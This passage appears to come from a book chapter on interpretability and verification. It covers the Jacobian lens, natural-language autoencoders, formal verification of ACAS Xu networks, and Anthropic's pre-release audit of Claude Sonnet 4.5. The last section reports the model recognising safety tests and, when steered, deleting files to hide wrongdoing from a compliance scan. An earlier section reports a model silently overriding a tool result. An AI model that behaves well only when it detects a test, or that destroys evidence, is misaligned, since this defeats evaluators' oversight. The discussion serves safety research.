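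They found the curve with the help of ten dictionary features, each active over a range of counts. For example, one responds to counts from about 35 to 55, and another to counts from about 45 to 65. At a count of 50, both are active, and their relative strength shows where the model is on the curve.

To decide whether to break the line, the model compares the count with the line width, which lies on a curve of its own. Attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular distance from the edge. For example, if each character is a step of 6 degrees on a circle, a count of 42 is at 252 degrees and a width of 50 is at 300. A head that rotates the count by 48 degrees lines the two up, and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. A count of 27 would end up at 210 degrees, a right angle away from the width, and the dot product would be 0. This head therefore responds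 most strongly when eight characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model then stores the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Two tests support this account. Zeroing the curve's dimensions had a large effect only where the next piece of text was a line break. When the researchers replaced the position on the curve with the average position for another count, the model broke lines as if that count were correct. They also constructed character sequences that disrupted the counting, much as an optical illusion disrupts vision.

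As with modular addition, people can follow the explanation even though the code is spread over many units. However, Gurnee and colleagues could find the curve only because they knew which quantity to look for, and the analysis took them a lot of time. They had first tried probes and interventions without a graph, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. The dictionary features helped them find the curve, but split it into ten pieces with many interactions between them. They call this a "complexity tax" on the explanation. Nobody yet has a general method for finding such shapes when the quantity is unknown.

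### The Jacobian lens

Both of these methods require a trained dictionary and a lot of analysis for each example. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes much less work. It turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory of human consciousness, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

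A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if a number in an earlier layer rose slightly. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the lens for that layer is

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation vector h, one computes

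word scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and W is the table of weights that the model itself uses to turn final activations into scores for words.

The average lets the lens show an intermediate step and not just the answer. Suppose a direction in the stream represents spiders. The next table uses invented numbers to show how much adding one unit of this direction would raise the scores of two words later in the text.

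| Prompt asks | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| How many legs the animal has | 2 | 3 |
| What the animal is called | 4 | 0 |
| Where the animal lives | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 |

"Eight" would rank first on the first prompt alone, but "spider" ranks first in the average. This is because the direction leads to "eight" only when the question is about legs.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W to the intermediate activations directly. It assumes that every layer uses the same directions for the same words, which is roughly true near the end of a model but not in earlier layers. The J-lens corrects for the differences between layers.

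Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

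The lens can also show the order of the steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top reading from Opus 4.5 was 21 about 71 percent of the way through the model, 42 at about 79 percent, and the answer, 49, only in the last few layers.

The swaps might have another explanation. If the direction for "France" partly overlaps with the one for "Paris", exchanging France for China might change the capital without any intermediate step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. An outside researcher, whom Anthropic had asked for a public assessment, finds this convincing in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. But when the researcher's team repeated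 the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so the overlap may matter in other models.

### The J-space

At each layer, the lens has one direction for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. These directions outnumber the stream's dimensions, so combining enough of them might reproduce any activation. The paper defines the J-space more narrowly, as all the points reachable by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25.

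We can see the limit's effect in a two-dimensional example where "spider" is the direction (1, 0) and "legs" is (0, 1). If the limit is one direction, the J-space consists of two half-lines. The J-space part of the activation (2, 0.5) is then the nearest point on either half-line, (2, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0.5). If the limit is two, the J-space part is the whole activation. The size of the J-space depends on this limit, which the researchers describe as somewhat arbitrary. They chose 25 because about that many directions were typically active above the level of a random control.

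With this definition, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in Sonnet's activations. It carried readable content from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly gave the word the model was about to write.

A small share of the variance can have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it. In the activation (3, 1), the second number contributes only a tenth of the squared length. But a later unit with weights 0.1 and 5 would receive 0.3 from the first number and 5 from the second. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar effect in the model's middle layers, where the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones.

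The researchers also tested the two parts of the activations separately. On 90 two-step questions, they made a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when they also held the concept's J-space part fixed. So most of the remainder's effect came from altering the J-space later on.

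The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet could therefore explain most of the variance and still leave out a small part that decides an answer.

### What happens without it

If intermediate steps depend on the J-space, removing it should lower performance on tasks that need such steps but not on other tasks. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero.

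The model could still write fluently, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. It also did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer stated in a passage. But its summaries, translations and sonnets got worse, scoring well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The J-space therefore supports more than chains of factual steps. On school mathematics problems, the damage was much smaller when the model wrote out its working. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the written text held the intermediate results that would otherwise have been in the J-space.

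Not all steps pass through the J-space. In the line-break task, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of a fixed width, and the lens showed no number words. The researchers replaced every J-lens direction for a count in the forties with one for a count in the sixties, and the model still broke the line in the same place. When they asked the model how long the line was, number words appeared in the readings, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the replacement changed the answer from F to S. The model seems to make the count available in words only when the task calls for it.

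Someone who used only the lens would therefore miss the count during ordinary line-breaking. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that, similarly, a model that had practised a harmful behaviour enough might carry it out without any sign in the J-space.

The readings are also limited to concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two separate words. They don't show how concepts fit together, so "dog", "cat" and "chase" could mean that a dog chases a cat or that a cat chases a dog. Some readings make no sense to anyone.

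The vocabulary affects which steps a reading can show. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single entries. The reviewer's team found that entries meaning roughly "what does it mean" often appeared in readings of ambiguous sentences, and that suppressing them made the model worse at working out the context. An English vocabulary may have no single entry for such a step, even if the model takes it.

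The reviewer also distinguishes the variables in a computation from its algorithm. The lens can show that 21 comes before 42, but not how the model doubles a number. The reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about what a model is doing, but less clearly useful for confirming them.

### Which slopes belong in the average?

The lens replaces everything that happens after a layer with one table of slopes. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) work out when this is a good approximation. They prove that the average slope equals the slope of the straight line that best fits the later activations if the intermediate activations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

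The function f(h) = h³ has a slope of 3h² at h. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is 3, and so is the slope of the best-fitting line. But if h is only ever −1 or 1, the output equals h, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 1, while the average slope is still 3. Even the best-fitting line leaves a second kind of error, because a straight line can't match a curve exactly.

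In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors were largest in the early layers and shrank toward the output. This may explain why the lens produces mostly noise in the first third of a model. Another possible explanation is that early layers contain no intermediate results that the model could put into words.

A lens that matches the model's output more closely is not necessarily better, though. The tuned lens, an older method, uses a linear map trained to match that output, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that it tended to skip ahead to the answer. Such a map can learn that spiders often go with "eight" and show "eight" when someone looking for the intermediate step needs to see "spider".

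Yan and colleagues also found that a few pairs of positions account for most of the influence of earlier activations on later ones. They recomputed the lens from only the most influential 20 percent of pairs. Averaged over six tasks, the number of places in a text where the correct intermediate concept was among the top ten words rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Using only the top 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. But on multi-step questions, the 20 percent filter made almost no difference (16.4 places instead of 16.6). Yan and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress, and the results come from one model with eight billion weights.

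Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), researchers at Anthropic, describe a related method, the J++ lens, in a preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate average for each. It then combines these averages using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also borrows from the R-lens, a variant that changes how slopes pass back through some of the nonlinear functions. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* credits this change with clearer readings in early layers. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens showed intermediate results more reliably than either of the others. The refinements make the average less noisy, but the J++ lens is still one linear map for each layer.

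The lens may also work less well in small models. In *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, the lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even after the author increased the sample from 30 to 150 sequences. Sample size probably doesn't explain this result, since Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000. They had studied only large models and said they didn't know whether smaller ones have a similar J-space.

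### Putting activations into sentences

A list of words can't say how the words are related, but a sentence can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to translate activations into text and back. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average of

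|h − reconstruction from z|²

Both begin as copies of the model under study. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers train it to summarize the text that led to each activation. The pair then explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, for example by using the order of the sentences to carry information. The researchers tested for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

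The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. For the poem about the carrot, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. In that description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match, though some of the new lines were odd.

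This could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but instructions earlier in the prompt showed that it would get a reward for an even one. It nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers much more common. This is better evidence that the description had captured an intermediate result, because the edit mentioned no particular answer.

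Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that many details in the descriptions are invented. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentions. The verbalizer is a language model, so it can guess at plausible details. Training may also encourage such guesses, since a false detail on the right subject can still help the reconstructor get close to the original vector. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims on a related subject and then unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

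Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were correct more often than those that appeared once. These are useful rules of thumb, but the researchers could establish them only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They could not check claims about the model's reasoning this way. The rules may not hold for those claims, because a plausible but false account of the reasoning could also recur at many positions. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 was also plausible, and it took a graph of the computation to show that it was wrong.

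Descriptions are therefore most useful when another method can test them. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and its answer drew more on this earlier result than on the tool's.

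## ACAS Xu: proving what a network does without explaining it

An engineer who wants to put a network in an aircraft needs to know what the network will do in situations nobody has tested. For some networks, a computer can prove this even if nobody knows what the units represent. The best-known example is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft.

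### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu chooses between five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The standard version looks up each advisory's score in a table that covers 120 million situations. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

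In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained networks to reproduce the table's scores. One large network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces a score for each of the five possible advisories, and the system gives the advisory with the best score. In the version that verification researchers usually study, each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights and biases. All 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes of storage.

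In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 per 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues pointed out that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state. An average rate also doesn't show where a network goes wrong. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks gave the same advisory in 92 to 99 percent of the situations where the tables' advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it is a turn. The simulations suggest that many of these differences are harmless, but they are concentrated in the situations where a mistake could cause a collision.

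### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. Each statement, or property, specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. Reluplex searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

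If the network had no ReLUs, the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, would settle the question quickly. A ReLU is also linear once we know whether it is on (its input is positive) or off. We could therefore solve a separate linear problem for every combination of on and off, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

A tiny network shows why most of these cases are unnecessary:

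h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = 2h₁ − 3h₂

Suppose x lies between 0 and 2, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 3. We can start with intervals, as in Thrun's method for extracting rules. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The largest y these intervals allow is 2 × 2 − 3 × 0 = 4, so they don't prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, which can't occur together. If h₁ is 2, then x is 2 and h₂ must be 1.

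We can tighten the bound by splitting the second unit into its two cases:

| Second unit | x | h₂ | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 to 1 | 0 | 2x | 0 to 2 |
| On | 1 to 2 | x − 1 | 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x | 1 to 2 |

In both cases y is at most 2, which proves the property. We didn't have to split the first unit, because x is never negative, so h₁ always equals x. If we had tried to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample at x = 1.

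Reluplex avoids most of the work in the same way. It first tries to repair a candidate solution in which some ReLUs have the wrong output, and splits a unit only if several repairs fail to settle it. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about 10 percent of the units, the tighter bounds settled the rest. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

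### What Reluplex proved

They tested ten properties, each on between one and 45 of the networks. Six of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
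| If an intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

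The counterexample in the last row revealed a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table there. Simulations had already suggested this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the behaviour of the 35 networks in the fourth row acceptable, because the system is meant to favour repeating its previous advisory. The property tested in that row had not described the intended behaviour well.

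Boniol and colleagues found a similar problem when they checked the original tables. Reluplex had proved the "strong right" property for a network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". The table itself violates this property when the previous advisory was a right turn. Engineers can't learn from a proof whether they have chosen the right property, or whether it should apply more widely.

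None of the ten properties states that two aircraft will not collide. Proving that would require following a sequence of advisories and the aircraft's movements in response. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no such proof covered every starting position, and sought evidence that the networks prevent near-collisions.

### Verification tools in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Under the rules described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), tools run on hardware of equal cost, and participants choose their settings before the final tests become public. The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu problems based on the same ten properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen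 and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all of them, including those Reluplex had left unfinished, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The results were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties tested on it, which concerned changes to the pixels of particular images. But it proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. A network's size therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The functions inside it and the width of the input region also matter. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the test's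 designers had removed most of the false properties, so the test would rarely expose a wrong proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tests.

A guarantee can be wrong if the program that produces it makes a mistake. Reluplex used rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee correct results. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN was one of the eight, with a single such failure. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

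Language models are much harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a method which only runs the model may have to try every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten pieces. To avoid this, a proof needs a set of inputs with a compact formal description, such as a simple grammar. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that tools for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that what they prove is true but they can fail to prove true properties, as the intervals did above. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, within a small neighbourhood of each input tested. This is progress, but far from a guarantee about what the whole model will write.

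### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof covers every input in its region, including rare ones that random testing would probably miss. But someone first has to define the region and the condition mathematically. This is possible for "no strong turn if vertical separation is large", because the separation is an input and the turn is an output.

"Do not deceive" is not a property of this kind, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker takes to be true and what the listener will conclude, and neither is an output of the network. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that its tool had returned 492, nobody could have told from the number alone that the model had relied on its own calculation. A formal definition of deception would have to refer to something inside the model that represents what it takes to be true, and researchers would first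 need a partial explanation to find it.

Engineers can sometimes prove a narrower property instead. One of the competition's tests, safeNLP, draws on the requirement in European law that chatbots disclose that they are not human. It uses a small network that takes a sentence as a list of 30 numbers and detects whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated variations of each such question and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to prove is that the network classifies every point in the box as this kind of question. The test contained 1,080 properties, including similar ones about medical questions. The best tools proved 418 of them and found counterexamples to the other 662.

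Even a complete set of proofs would leave out most of what the law is about. A new way of asking the question could fall outside the box, and some points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, or the chatbot that has to give an honest answer.

### Better explanations, shorter proofs

Verification tools don't need an explanation of the network, but one can make a proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92 percent of the time on average. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can prove each model's accuracy by trying them all, as it can for the modular addition network. Longer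 lists would soon make this impossible, so the researchers asked how much accuracy a shorter proof could guarantee.

They first worked out how the models find the largest number. A single attention head attends most strongly to large numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list 50, 49, 47, 3, the 50 therefore gets 76 percent of the attention, the 49 gets 22 percent and the 47 gets 2 percent, so the model copies mostly the 50.

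The researchers used this knowledge to skip cases. They proved that a model of this design must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists, each using at most three different numbers from the original. In other proofs, they saved more work by considering attention and copying separately and assuming the worst case for each.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
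|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, allowing for shared numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without this allowance | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the last row has the same weakness as the intervals in the tiny network. Two parts of the calculation depend on the same number, but the proof allows that number to have a different value in each. The proof in the third row first separates out each number's average effect, which avoids much of this error with about the same amount of calculation.

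More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs assumed that attention depended only on the size of each number. The closer this assumption was to the truth for a particular model, the higher the accuracy that a proof of the same length could guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to assess explanations for both accuracy and simplicity. If an explanation is wrong, the proof's guarantee gets weaker but remains true, which is an important advantage over the intervention tests that several rival explanations of a network can pass.

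The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small leftover effects that no explanation accounts for. If 100 leftover parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the total will usually be around 0.1 in size, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a total of 1. In the transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. This would be a serious problem for large models, because the estimated error can grow through many more layers.

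Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, hope to solve this problem with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect a system's large-scale behaviour. If researchers could show that certain details of a network hardly matter at a larger scale, they could put a limit on the effect of ignoring them. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet provide such guarantees. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about comparing brains with gases apply here too, since a trained network may have few details that can safely be averaged away.

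### What aviation regulators ask for

Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but they can't do this for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed what it calls learning assurance, in which it asks developers for evidence about the whole process that produced the network. EASA described this approach most fully in its 2024 guidance on machine learning.

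Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They must keep the test data separate from the training data, document how they trained the model, and show that it performs well on new inputs and under disturbances. They must then verify the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because converting it for different hardware can change its behaviour.

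Formal proofs can supply part of this evidence. Collins Aerospace, which worked with EASA on a 2023 report about formal methods, contributed a test to the verification competition. The networks in the test estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One of the properties to check is that small changes in the sensor readings do not change the estimate too much. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools solved all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

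EASA treats explainability as a separate requirement with two parts. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need information about how the system works and why it behaved as it did. Pilots and other users need explanations they can use while operating it. In case developers cannot make the system's inner workings clear enough, the guidance also provides for measures to reduce the remaining risk. The guidance was not binding, but in November 2025 EASA began a consultation on turning it into formal specifications.

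Some researchers have proposed a "safety net" for ACAS Xu that switches back to the original table wherever the network is known to be unreliable. Boniol and colleagues report that this raises the storage needed for one table from 0.5 to at least 65 megabytes. They instead do without the network, storing each table's advisories as a diagram of yes-or-no questions and merging identical branches. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, match the tables exactly and are easy to check. However, they don't store the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders. Replacing the network this way is possible only because the table already defines the right answer for every situation, and language models have no such table.

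### The comparison with medicines

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that people should not demand explanations from AI systems that they don't demand elsewhere in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. They rely on both drugs because trials and experience show that the drugs work. London also warns that a plausible theory can lead doctors to trust a treatment without enough evidence. For example, the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) was designed to spare the stomach by blocking only one of the two enzymes that aspirin blocks. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

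London is right that good evidence of performance can be worth more than an explanation. A hospital should prefer a well-tested network for reading scans to a less accurate system that it can explain. But his argument depends on testing a system for the task it will perform, and he recommends using such systems only for tasks on which people have validated them. This is feasible for a network that reads one kind of scan, but much harder for a general language model, because users keep giving it tasks that nobody has tested it on.

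Trials also work because patients outside a trial usually respond to a drug much as similar patients in it did. Networks can respond less consistently to similar inputs. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network around five arbitrary points and found that small changes in the inputs could change the advisory at some of them. A drug can also be worth using despite a small number of serious side effects if its benefits are large enough, whereas some uses of AI require confidence that a harmful output will almost never occur. Unlike a drug, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

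## Claude Sonnet 4.5: partial explanations in a safety audit

In 2025, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80 percent of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic's researchers then examined the model's activations to find out how far they could trust the result.

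### What a clean test shows

Testing can give strong assurance without any explanation of the model. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of cases, and we try n cases drawn independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, we can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so p is about 3/n.

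| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it avoids the weakness of the theorem that guaranteed nothing about NETtalk. But it assumes that the trials are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of three scenarios don't count as 3,000 trials. It also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the model.

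The second assumption can fail if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. It will fail 0.5 percent of tests, and a run of 100 tests will show no failures about 61 percent of the time. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.5 percent estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the 5 percent rate in real cases.

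### The audit before release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that came with the model, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Anthropic did the audit because the model mentioned tests more and more often as training went on, and models that mention a test rarely go on to do anything harmful. Discarding the trials in which the model mentions a test would not help if the model sometimes represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one.

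To look for changes during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot of the model, checked that it worked on other snapshots, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. The ten features that had increased most on the test scenarios included several for fake or fictional content, but the features had hardly changed on ordinary documents. For the 100 tempting scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

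The researchers found the same trend in the model's outputs. For each possible next piece of text, they took its score in Sonnet 4.5 and added its increase over the score in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. For instance, a score that had risen from 1 to 3 became 5. This exaggerated version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the real model had not mentioned one.

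To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions that might represent it. Ten were dictionary features. The researchers made the other four by comparing pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations after "The following is a real scenario" from those after "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction at every position in the text and counted its misaligned actions (misconduct that the scenarios invited, such as deleting evidence).

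| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 scenarios | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

On the 100 scenarios, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With most directions, the model took misaligned actions in none of the scenarios or in 1 to 5 percent of them, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random dictionary features at the same strength. The model then mentioned tests somewhat less often but never took a misaligned action.

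In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan could soon uncover this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused to delete them and promised to be open about what had happened. When the researchers steered it away from "testing" and toward "conversation", it finished its routine work and deleted the files.

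The model's original reply did not mention a test, so awareness of tests may influence its behavior even when it writes nothing about them. But the steered model also deleted the files without any written deliberation, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may just have made the model reason less well.

### What the audit could and could not support

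The audit supports the claim that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on these tests depended on internal signs that the situation was artificial. The random directions had no such effect. To look for a connection without steering, the researchers also ran an earlier snapshot ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and excluded the runs in which it mentioned a test. In the remaining runs, four of the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly, so they account for only a small part of the difference between good and bad runs.

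We can't conclude from the audit how often the model would misbehave in real use. The misalignment rate of roughly 8 percent under steering was near the top of the range for 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. A different strength might have given a different rate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, therefore goes too far when it says that steering revealed the misalignment rate and so repaired the test. The scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so they may be a poor guide to unfamiliar situations.

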